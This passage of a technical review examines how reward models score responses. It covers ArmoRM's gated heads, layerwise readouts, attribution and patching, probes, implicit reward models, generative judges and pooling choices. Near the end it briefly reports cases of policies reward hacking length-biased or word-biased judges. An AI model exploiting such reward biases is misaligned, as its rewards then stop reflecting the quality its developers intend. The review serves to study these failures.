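Skywork has an ordinary scalar head. ArmoRM has 19 heads, one for each kind of rating in its training data. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it in three steps:

1. They took the network of an existing reward model and froze it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, the model's documentation, identify it as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, one of the models tested on RM-Bench.
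2. They fitted the 19 heads by linear regression, so that each predicts one rating, such as helpfulness or safety, from the final hidden state.
3. They trained a small gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and gives each head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Most of the heads' scores rose with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each before weighting them:

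r′_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity

R = Σ g_i(prompt) × r′_i

Here g_i is the gate's weight for head i. Wang and colleagues chose each λ_i so that r′_i had no rank correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset.

For any one prompt, R is still a linear function of the final hidden state, but the reward direction changes with the prompt. In the documentation's example, the user asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the largest coefficients are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. Code complexity has little to do with a list of synonyms, so the heads' names can be a poor guide to why a response got its score.

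### Reading the score at every layer

Each layer has two sublayers, an attention operation and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Both add their output to a running vector, which keeps the same size throughout. Nadaf can therefore apply the reward direction w to the end token's vector after any layer ℓ:

r(ℓ) = w·h(ℓ) + b

For a preference pair, Δ(ℓ) is the difference in r(ℓ) between the two responses. The crystallisation depth is the first layer at which Δ(ℓ) reaches half its final value, as a fraction of the network's depth. If the final difference is 9.4 and Δ(ℓ) first reaches 4.7 after 29 of the 32 layers, the crystallisation depth is about 0.91.

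Nadaf used about 695 pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the mean depth, with its standard deviation, and the mean size of the final difference.

| Pairs | Skywork, depth | Skywork, difference | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
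| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

### Does safety come before style?

In Skywork, the difference forms slightly earlier for safety than for verbosity, by 0.03, or about one layer. In ArmoRM, it forms about three layers later for safety. Both gaps are roughly three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But they are in opposite directions, so they don't support a general rule that the difference forms in earlier layers for safety and later ones for style.

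The depths also don't show when the network detects something, because training fitted w only to the last layer. An earlier layer may encode harm clearly in another direction, and the projection onto w would then be close to zero until a later layer represented that information along w. The method therefore favours late depths. The tuned lens, a variant for ordinary language models, fits a separate transformation for each layer and gives sharper readings of early layers, but Nadaf did not use a reward-model version of it.

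The network normalises the last vector before the head reads it, but the lens reads earlier vectors without normalising them. Because of this mismatch in scale, comparing an early difference with half of the final one could be misleading, although Nadaf reports that normalising at every layer changed the depths only slightly.

ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 heads, without the gate or the verbosity penalty. This average gives the verbosity head a positive weight, whereas the penalty is there to cancel verbosity's influence. The depths given for ArmoRM describe this average, which may behave quite differently from the model's actual score.

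Fitting a new probe at each layer avoids the bias towards late depths. Huo and colleagues did this at four layers in each of two other reward models, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters. The last layer gave the best results for all six properties they tested, including harmlessness and verbosity. In these models, at least, the last layer showed no sign of having lost information about harm that an earlier layer held.

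Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found a similar pattern without using a reward direction or a probe. The hidden states of responses with different preference labels were less similar than those of responses with the same label, and the gap widened with depth. However, they measured this in a policy rather than a reward model, and the labels reflect preferences in general, which may include preferences for style.

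### Why attribution and patching disagree

Since every sublayer adds to the same running vector, the final score is a constant plus 65 contributions, one from the token's initial vector and one from each of the 64 sublayers. A sublayer with output u contributes w·u. Nadaf calls this component attribution.

In Skywork, the MLPs of the last three layers contributed most. The final layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. This result and the late crystallisation depths are not independent evidence, because Δ(ℓ) is the sum of the differences in contributions up to layer ℓ. In ArmoRM, an MLP in the middle of the network was among the ten largest contributors in 139 of 200 safety pairs. This weakly suggests earlier processing, but safety also had the latest mean crystallisation depth of ArmoRM's four groups.

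Nadaf also used activation patching. He ran the network on the chosen response, replaced one sublayer's output with its output for the rejected response, and recorded how much the score changed. He then ranked the 64 sublayers by each method and compared the rankings.

| Pair | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
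| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

For safety, the rankings were almost unrelated. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the final MLP contributed the most (5.60), but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31.

We should expect some disagreement between attribution and patching. Suppose an early MLP detects the word "explosive" and writes this information in a direction at right angles to w, and a late MLP uses it to lower the score by 5. Attribution assigns the whole drop to the late MLP, although the early one was just as necessary. Patching also detects the early MLP's effect.

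Nadaf also suggests that the late MLPs are redundant, with other parts of the network compensating when one is patched. Redundancy can't explain the result for the final MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. A more likely cause is that the two responses differ in length, since the library replaces outputs only up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected response is shorter, the chosen response's end token keeps its own output, and changing the final MLP at earlier tokens cannot affect the score. If the rejected response is longer, the end token receives an output from partway through it.

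The large effect of the first MLP is also suspicious. Turning a chosen response into the rejected one should change the score by the difference between their scores, which averaged 6.4 for helpfulness. A change of 30 suggests that mixing two texts at the same positions put the network in a state that no real response would produce. The library includes a check for such states, but Nadaf reports this comparison only with the plain method.

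Each correlation also comes from a single preference pair. The 64 sublayers all process the same two responses, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a large contribution as a cause, but it doesn't show which layers matter for safety in general.

### A direction for verbosity

Nadaf also looked for directions that correspond to particular concepts. For verbosity, he subtracted the hidden states of concise texts from those of verbose ones, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. Fein and colleagues use probe directions to reduce such biases in reward models.

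The cosine between this direction and w, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two align, was 0.323 in Skywork and −0.052 in ArmoRM. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so Skywork's value is far larger than chance would explain.

The evidence that the direction represents verbosity is weaker. All six concepts Nadaf tested in Skywork had similar cosines, from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Confidence, roughly the opposite of hedging, had a cosine of 0.261. If the hedging and confidence directions both raise the score, they probably share something else, such as the general difference between a fuller text and a poorer one. In a separate analysis, Skywork's directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity also resembled one another, with cosines from 0.534 to 0.917.

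Nadaf then added multiples of the verbosity direction to the hidden state. Each unit raised Skywork's score by 0.911 and lowered ArmoRM's by 0.0032. The Skywork result adds little to the cosine. By default, the library adds the direction v in the last layer, where a linear head gives

w·(h + αv) − w·h = α × |w| × cos(w, v)

Normalisation complicates this slightly, but for all six concepts the effect was 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine. A linear head would produce straight lines like Nadaf's for almost any direction. The effect of verbosity on real scores also depends on how far apart verbose and concise responses lie along v, a distance the paper doesn't report.

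A direct test of length gave the opposite sign. Nadaf scored pairs with the same content, one version three to four times as long as the other. Skywork scored the shorter versions higher (Cohen's d = −1.13), and ArmoRM scored the two about the same (d = −0.02). But Nadaf used only three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and flattery, and one for repetition.

Cohen's d divides the mean difference by the standard deviation, which is very unstable in such small samples. Two differences of −1.0 and −1.1 give a d of about −15, while the larger differences −1 and −3 give only −1.4. For repetition, the standard deviation was zero, so d came out as infinity. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias, so these tests can't show whether either model favours style.

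### Probing ArmoRM's own scores

ArmoRM's named heads seem to offer a simpler way to find safety in the hidden state. An informal audit tested them on 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF. For each head, it trained a linear probe on the final hidden state to predict whether the head's score was above or below its median. The probe for the head labelled safety was right 87.7% of the time, and accuracy for the other heads ranged from 73.8% to 92.3%.

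This accuracy is almost guaranteed. The head's score is w_i·h + b_i, so a straight boundary in the space of hidden states already separates scores above the median from scores below it. A linear probe given all 4,096 numbers in h could reproduce this boundary exactly. The audit's probes fell short of 100% largely because they were given only a 50-number summary of h and limited training data. A head with random weights would be just as linear. The figure of 0.877 therefore shows that the probe recovered most of the head's score, but not that the score reflects safety.

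The correlations between the heads' scores are more informative. Helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.943, safety and honesty had 0.863, and 25 of the 171 pairs of heads exceeded 0.7. Yet the heads' weight vectors were nearly at right angles. Both findings can hold because separate heads still give correlated scores when the properties they score vary together in the responses. In the worked example of the first section, safety and length occupied separate coordinates, but every safe training response was also long, so a head for each would have given perfectly correlated scores.

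The audit must also have attached some labels to the wrong heads, because its labels include harmlessness, engagement, relevance and depth, none of which appears in ArmoRM's official list. The safety label may be one of the misplaced ones. The head labelled safety ranked 95% of RewardBench's offensive-request pairs correctly, but also 81% of its mathematics pairs, which suggests that it reflects general quality as well. The verbosity label is better supported, because its head agreed with human ratings on 95% of 200 pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity.

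### Probes with independent labels

Huo and colleagues avoided the circularity by using existing datasets that label responses for six properties. Each probe has to detect a property that someone else rated without using the reward model's score. The table gives accuracies for the simpler version of the test, which has two classes per property.

| Property | RM-Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FsfairX | ArmoRM | Skywork |
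|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 80.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 89.0% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 66.3% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 70.8% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 67.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 81.9% |

The probes' strong results on complexity and verbosity are weak evidence that the models encode these features clearly. In the training data, 87% of responses belong to the simpler class and 75% to the more concise one, so a probe can do well by always predicting the more common class.

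RM-Gemma-2B's column probably shows the accuracy of that strategy on the test set. An unrelated reward model with 3 billion parameters had the same six accuracies to within 0.2 percentage points, which would be very unlikely if the probes were detecting real differences between responses. If so, harmlessness is the only property that the other four models' probes predicted better than a constant answer would. UltraRM-13B's 54.5% for harmlessness would then mean that its probe failed to learn, which fits the evidence from XSTest that UltraRM's hidden state contains some information about harm.

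Huo and colleagues list the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a baseline without preference training. Its 80.4% for harmlessness suggests that much of the information about harmlessness is present before reward training starts. Skywork, which comes from the same family, has a higher figure, so there is no sign that reward training erased this information.

Huo and colleagues also tried to identify which properties a reward model relies on for a given response. They grouped hidden states by property and measured how close a new response's state was to the centre of each group. This distance doesn't involve w, so it can show what a response resembles but not what determines its score. The distance was still useful for spotting unusual responses. When reinforcement learning skipped responses far from every centre, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and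 54.3% with random skipping.

### One network with two sets of preferences

FsfairX and ArmoRM show the difference between encoding a feature and using it. They share a frozen network, so a given text produces the same final hidden state in both, and their probe accuracies are almost identical. However, Wang and colleagues found that the two models' scores differ on RewardBench.

| RewardBench category | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
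|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Chat, hard | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 97.3% |

ArmoRM's heads and gate were trained on additional data, but they could only learn to use information that the frozen network already produced. FsfairX's head left some of that information unused. ArmoRM's gate also uses the last token of the prompt, so part of the gain may come from that token.

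Because the two models share a network, the differences between them on links and emojis in the earlier tests of individual formats must come from the heads, the gate and the verbosity penalty. Both models strongly prefer bold type, even though ArmoRM corrects for verbosity.

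## Scalar heads compared with token probabilities and written verdicts

If reading a single hidden state makes reward models rely on surface features, designs that score responses in another way should rely on them less. Two common alternatives are implicit reward models, which compute a score from the probabilities a language model assigns to the response's tokens, and generative judges, which are language models that write a verdict or a grade.

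### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, their term for models with a scalar head. The explicit score is w·h, as before, and the implicit score is

r_implicit = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Direct preference optimisation applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the implicit score β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), so every chatbot trained that way is also a reward model. Here π(y|x) is the probability the trained language model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability the same model gave it before training, and β is a positive constant. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit score is a sum with one term per token, and no single vector has to represent the whole response.

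Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same six chatbot models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 2,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also used the same loss, optimiser and number of epochs. Both kinds ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so any difference on new pairs comes from how they generalise.

### A theorem on unseen tokens

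Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can fit its training data perfectly yet learn nothing about words outside that data. The theorem assumes that the hidden states stay fixed during training, every response is one token long, and both kinds of model can fit the training set.

A language model stores a vector u for each token in its vocabulary and computes the token's probability from u·h, where h is the hidden state just before the token. For a one-token response, h depends only on the prompt. A training step on one pair adds a multiple of h to the chosen token's vector, subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's vector and leaves all others unchanged. Suppose "yes" is chosen over "no" in training and the test compares "certainly" with "never". Training has not changed the vectors for the two new words, so their scores are equal, and accuracy on such pairs stays at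 50% however long training lasts.

An explicit model reads the hidden state after the response, so when training raises the score of "yes", the score of "certainly" also rises if the two words produce similar states. With enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every unseen pair that the widest-margin direction ranks correctly. In the worked example in the first section, that direction put most of its weight on length. The theorem therefore rules out dependence on particular words, but not on a strong length signal in the hidden state.

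In a small experiment without the first two assumptions, the models learned to prefer agreement ("In my view, the answer is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: no"). On reworded responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. A score this far below 50% means training pushed the reworded responses in the wrong direction. Shared words may explain part of this, since both reworded agreements began with "My", as did two of the four disagreements used in training.

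### Accuracy with new wording and new subjects

For the main test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses in 200 held-out chat pairs. Mathematics and code were the new subjects. The last column shows a third kind of model, which is asked whether the answer to a question is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as its score.

| Test set | Scalar head | Token probabilities | Probability of "Yes" |
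|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.6% |

The scalar heads were more accurate than the implicit models on all four chat sets. However, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both (6.5 and 6.7 percentage points), and translation reduced the scalar heads' accuracy more. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test pairs already differ in wording from the training pairs, which would explain why the implicit models were less accurate even before the test pairs were paraphrased or translated.

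Their experiment with mathematical training data gives clearer evidence. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, the scalar heads and the implicit models both scored about 97% on new pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which have the same subject but different wording, the scalar heads scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against the idea that implicit models are weaker because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They tested the models on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the explicit ones, yet produced no correct routes.

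### What the comparison says about the readout

These results suggest that reading the score from a hidden state is not the only cause of superficial scoring. The implicit score, which uses every token's probability, depended more on exact wording than the explicit score, which is read from one vector. Razin and colleagues also trained an explicit model on the average of the hidden states at all response tokens. It showed the same pattern as the standard explicit model, so the implicit models' use of intermediate tokens does not explain the difference between the two types.

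Razin and colleagues varied words and subjects, but not length, Markdown or tone, and they did not test safety. The implicit models also did better on code and one of the mathematics sets, so their scores contain useful information that the scalar heads' scores lack. A single vector may still lose evidence about a long response, even if removing it does not stop reward models from relying on surface cues.

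The "Yes" model is a weaker test of the readout than it seems. If nearly all the probability falls on "Yes" and "No", then

log [P(Yes) / P(No)] = (u_Yes − u_No)·h

A model that scores by comparing the probabilities of two tokens is a scalar head whose reward direction starts from those tokens' existing vectors instead of random numbers, so it is unsurprising that the two methods have similar accuracies. A judge that writes an analysis before its verdict differs more, because it can attend to the response again with each token it writes.

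### Written verdicts on RM-Bench

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of judge with older scalar heads on RM-Bench, which sets correctness against style. The table gives overall scores:

| Model | Kind | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM5.3-flash | Prompted judge | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 73.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Judge trained to reason | 72.4% |
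| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Scalar head | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 70.6% |
| Skywork-8B-v0.2 | Scalar head | 70.0% |
| OpenRubric-8B | Judge trained to apply rubrics | 68.3% |
| ArmoRM-8B-v0.1 | Scalar head | 67.6% |

The best judges lead this table, but they differ from the scalar heads in size, training data and age as well as in how they score. Newer scalar heads reverse the order. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is well ahead of GLM5.3-flash. The fairest comparison holds the base model fixed. Qwen3-8B scores 70.6% as a prompted judge, and the Skywork model built on it scores 82.6% with a scalar head. This shows that a head on the final hidden state need not be worse than a written verdict from the same base model. It doesn't show that heads are better in general, because the scalar version was also trained on preference data.

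Scores for the same judge also vary between papers. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists 76.6% for the distilled RM-R1 model, 4.2 points higher than the score Wang and colleagues report. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between Skywork-8B-v0.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Small models that output a number can also beat large judges on narrow tasks. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters. On difficult translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi agreed with human ratings in 86% of pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, however, it agreed in only 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. On whether a summary is supported by its source, scores from a model trained for the task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, and no prompted judge exceeded 0.50.

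Written verdicts also take longer to produce than scalar scores. On the same two GPUs, the scalar heads finished RM-Bench in about seven minutes, while OpenRubric-8B took 4.7 hours and the distilled RM-R1 model took about 28 hours. This difference matters to developers because reinforcement learning requires a score for every sampled response.

### Length and formatting bias in judges

An overall RM-Bench score doesn't show how much style influenced a judge. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this influence directly for 11 generative judges and 7 scalar heads. They started with pairs of responses that had human preference labels. A language model rewrote both responses, adding a feature such as elaborate formatting to the worse one and removing it from the better one. A second model checked that the better response was still better. They then calculated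 the share of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

| Model | Kind | Length | Formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted judge | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | Prompted judge | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
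| Auto-J-13B | Trained judge | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar head | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar head | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar head | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% |

Scalar heads and judges both range from fairly robust to badly biased. With Qwen3-8B as the base model for both, length misled the prompted judge more than three times as often as the scalar head, and formatting misled them equally often. The two Skywork models built on Llama-3.1-8B differ by a factor of two on formatting, although they have the same kind of head. Zhou and colleagues credit more and better preference data for the newer series' robustness.

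The measure overstates the bias of the steadier models because it ignores verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Over all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by about 2 points. For the newer Llama-based Skywork model, the counts were 288 and 243 over the nine biases that apply to scalar heads, and the difference was not statistically significant. Auto-J's counts were 1,149 and 201, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

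Two other benchmarks also show no general advantage for judges. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests 24 reward models on responses with controlled styles, scalar heads had the best balance of accuracy and consistency, and generative models did much worse on writing tasks. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that accuracy correlated strongly with response length only for generative models, but this does not show that they prefer longer responses.

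### Judges as training rewards

A judge's verdict may not follow from its written explanation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual training rewards for generative reward models are based on the final verdict, not the critique before it. A judge could write about accuracy, choose the longer answer and still earn full reward whenever the longer answer is labelled as better.

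Policies can exploit judges as well as scalar heads. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a generative reward model that favoured long answers. More varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the architecture often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. The developers therefore monitored response length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to gain reward from length alone.

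*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar failures with judges that grade against written criteria. When a judge was biased towards certain words or self-praise, its reward kept rising while an unbiased reward stalled or fell. The resulting policies did worse on tests of the task they had trained on. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, some of them scored only slightly worse, possibly because that judge favoured the same features.

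### What developers use now

Public documents from 2025 and 2026 show that some developers kept trained reward models and others replaced them. These documents come from Chinese developers of open-weight models, so they don't show what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI use.

When a program can check the answer, developers often don't need a learned score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites DeepSeek-R1, which relied on rules such as checking a final answer or running code. For tasks that are harder to check, developers mix methods. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combines fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model to teach instruction following.

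Its successor, described in *GLM-5* (2026), uses rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models. Outcome reward models give a complete answer a single number. The term includes scalar heads but doesn't specify how the network produces the number. According to the developers, outcome models give steady scores and make training efficient, but a policy can exploit them more easily through superficial patterns. Generative models resist this better, but their scores vary more. The developers also add answers by human experts, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic responses.

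*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional scalar reward models with a generative reward model guided by rubrics, while rules and test cases still score tasks that are easy to check. The policy itself acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The paper describes the scoring as highly robust and attributes this to the model's reasoning. But a policy that grades its own answers may also reward its own stylistic habits, so it still needs to be tested for style bias.

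## Reading the score from more layers and more tokens

If the final hidden state leaves out evidence that other layers or tokens hold, a score that also uses those layers or tokens should be more accurate. An ideal test would keep the base model, the preference pairs and the loss fixed, and change only which hidden states the head receives. Few published comparisons do exactly this, but several come close.

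### One classifier for each layer

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, built a safety score that reads every layer of the language model whose responses it judges. They collected the last token's hidden state from each layer and trained one linear classifier per layer. A softmax gate, which produces positive weights that add up to 1, combines the classifiers' outputs:

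R = Σ g_ℓ × s_ℓ

Here s_ℓ is the output of the classifier for layer ℓ and g_ℓ is its weight. The training pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 83,000 questions with two responses each, which people labelled with help from GPT-4. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with 1 subtracted from the margin, so the chosen response has to score one point higher than the rejected one before the loss falls to log 2.

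Deng and colleagues used this score for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This lowered the average share of toxic responses from 41.1% to 25.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 26.1% to 14.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 38.4% to 36.3% for Llama-2-13B. The averages cover three sets of harmful prompts and two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge.

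They also compared the combined score with scores from the last, best and worst single layers. The best layer gave the least toxic responses and the worst layer the most. The paper contradicts itself about the last layer. One sentence reports that the last layer led to more toxicity than the combined score, but the next describes the combined score as "strictly worse" than the last layer's. That second sentence also calls the combined score close to optimal, so they may have meant the best layer. Until they clear this up, the comparison can't count for or against the last layer.

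The best-layer result is also less informative than it looks, because it comes from using the right answer to choose the most accurate layer separately for each response. If 32 classifiers, one per layer, were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, at least one would be right almost every time, even if no layer held more information than any other.

In a more useful comparison, Deng and colleagues used the combined score and a separately trained 7B reward model to rank the same kind of samples, eight per prompt. Of all the samples, 33.4% were toxic, compared with 20.8% of those ranked first by the combined score and 16.2% of those ranked first by the trained reward model. Training a network for the task therefore helped more than reading every layer of a network without that training.

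Style may account for part of the improvement. Deng and colleagues noticed in their case study that unsafe responses from the base models tended to be longer and more complex than safe ones, so a score that favoured short responses would also have lowered toxicity. On XSTest, selecting responses with either reward model mainly increased the share of partial refusals.

### Averaging over tokens

Deng and colleagues also replaced the last token's hidden states with averages over all tokens. The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's responses that Llama Guard 2 classified as toxic.

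| Prompts | No selection | Last token | Token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-teaming | 32.5% | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Salad-Bench | 35.2% | 17.7% | 43.4% |
| Real-Toxic-Prompts | 16.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |

On Salad-Bench, choosing by the token average was worse than not choosing at all, and MD-Judge gave the same ordering. Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging includes too much irrelevant information. A dangerous 20-token sentence makes up only 5% of the average over a 400-token response, but attention can give it much more weight in the last token's state.

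The disadvantage can shrink when training adapts the network to the readout. *You Only Judge Once* trained a reward model for images and video with each kind of pooling. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with the average of the tokens. Combining the first and last tokens in various ways gave 62.7% to 63.4%.

Using more tokens also makes little difference to probes for simpler properties. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions for sentiment in three language models. Averaging over tokens improved the AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two classes, by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of the gains was statistically significant. Taking the maximum over tokens was always worse than using the last one. However, the direction used for the maximum came from the last token and may not suit the others, so this result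 doesn't show that the other tokens lack information.

The choice of which token to treat as the last one can matter more than averaging. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) trained reward models from LLaMA-7B and got the highest accuracy by reading the last token of the text. Reading the end token just after it was clearly worse. According to the paper, LLaMA's pretraining included no end token, so the network had to learn what to store there from the preference data alone. Newer chatbots are trained with an end-of-turn token throughout, so the problem should be smaller for them.

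### Letting the prompt choose the pooling rule

The best token to read may depend on the task. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, argue that a mathematical solution often shows its quality in the final answer, while a harmful response may end with a safe-sounding remark that hides the harm before it. Their model, AdaJudge, first passes the hidden states through two or three additional transformer blocks. It then computes three vectors: the state at the last response token, the average over response tokens, and a weighted average whose weights the model learns. This last method, attention pooling, gives token t the weight

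β_t = exp(a·h_t + c) / Σ_j exp(a·h_j + c)

where a and c are learned parameters. Each of the three vectors gets its own score, and a router that also reads the prompt decides how to weight them:

r = π_last s_last + π_mean s_mean + π_att s_att

For example, a dangerous recipe that ends with a warning might score 1.0 from the last token, −2.0 from the average and −1.0 from attention pooling. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the final score is 0.2 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −1.1.

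Miao and colleagues trained AdaJudge and simpler models on the same set of about 40,500 preference pairs and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard condition compares a correct answer with an incorrect one written in a more elaborate style.

| Base model | Readout | Safety | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 80.8% | 93.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Token average | 85.8% | 91.5% | 41.4% |
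| Qwen3-4B | AdaJudge | 84.5% | 91.9% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 79.9% | 93.1% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Token average | 82.6% | 86.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 87.5% | 93.5% | 43.0% |

These results are the best evidence in this group that reading the score from the last token alone is a poor choice. Averaging raised safety accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points and hard accuracy by 6 to 9. But hard accuracy stayed below 50% with every readout, so style still outweighed content in most hard comparisons.

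A second experiment complicates the result for safety. Miao and colleagues kept the additional transformer blocks, again with Qwen3-4B, and changed only the pooling.

| Readout after the additional blocks | Safety | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 84.7% | 94.6% | 37.0% |
| Token average | 77.0% | 92.5% | 34.8% |
| Attention pooling | 81.4% | 93.0% | 38.7% |
| AdaJudge | 84.5% | 91.9% | 43.7% |

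Scoring from the last token was now nearly 8 points better on safety than averaging over tokens, and as good as the full AdaJudge. The additional blocks may have helped the last token gather evidence from the rest of the response. The simpler models also averaged over the prompt and the response, while AdaJudge averages over the response only. Variation between training runs could also explain the change, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. AdaJudge's advantage in the hard condition still holds, but this experiment contradicts the claim that judging safety requires an average over tokens.

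The router gave the last token little weight in every domain and favoured the average on safety prompts. Miao and colleagues conclude that the last token is generally insufficient once richer evidence is available. The weights only weakly support this, because the three vectors overlap heavily and a router can give little weight to one that works well alone, as the last token did on safety.

With a third base model, Phi-3.5-mini, the last-token version got 27.5% on safety and 34.4% overall, against 78.8% and 59.9% for the token average. Miao and colleagues describe the overall figure as near-random and attribute it to compressing a whole text into one token. But random guessing would give 50%, so the model systematically scored worse responses higher. A failed training run or a head that read the wrong token could also produce this result.

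### Six layers, two kinds of pooling and new labels

Multi-Head ProbeRM, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, reads both more layers and more tokens. They first trained ordinary scalar reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on about 95,000 preference pairs, then froze the networks. They took the hidden state at the end token and the average hidden state over the answer's tokens from each of six layers. They concatenated these into a vector z, which has 30,720 numbers for the 4B model and 49,152 for the 8B model.

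Five linear probes turn z into scores between 1 and 5 for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context:

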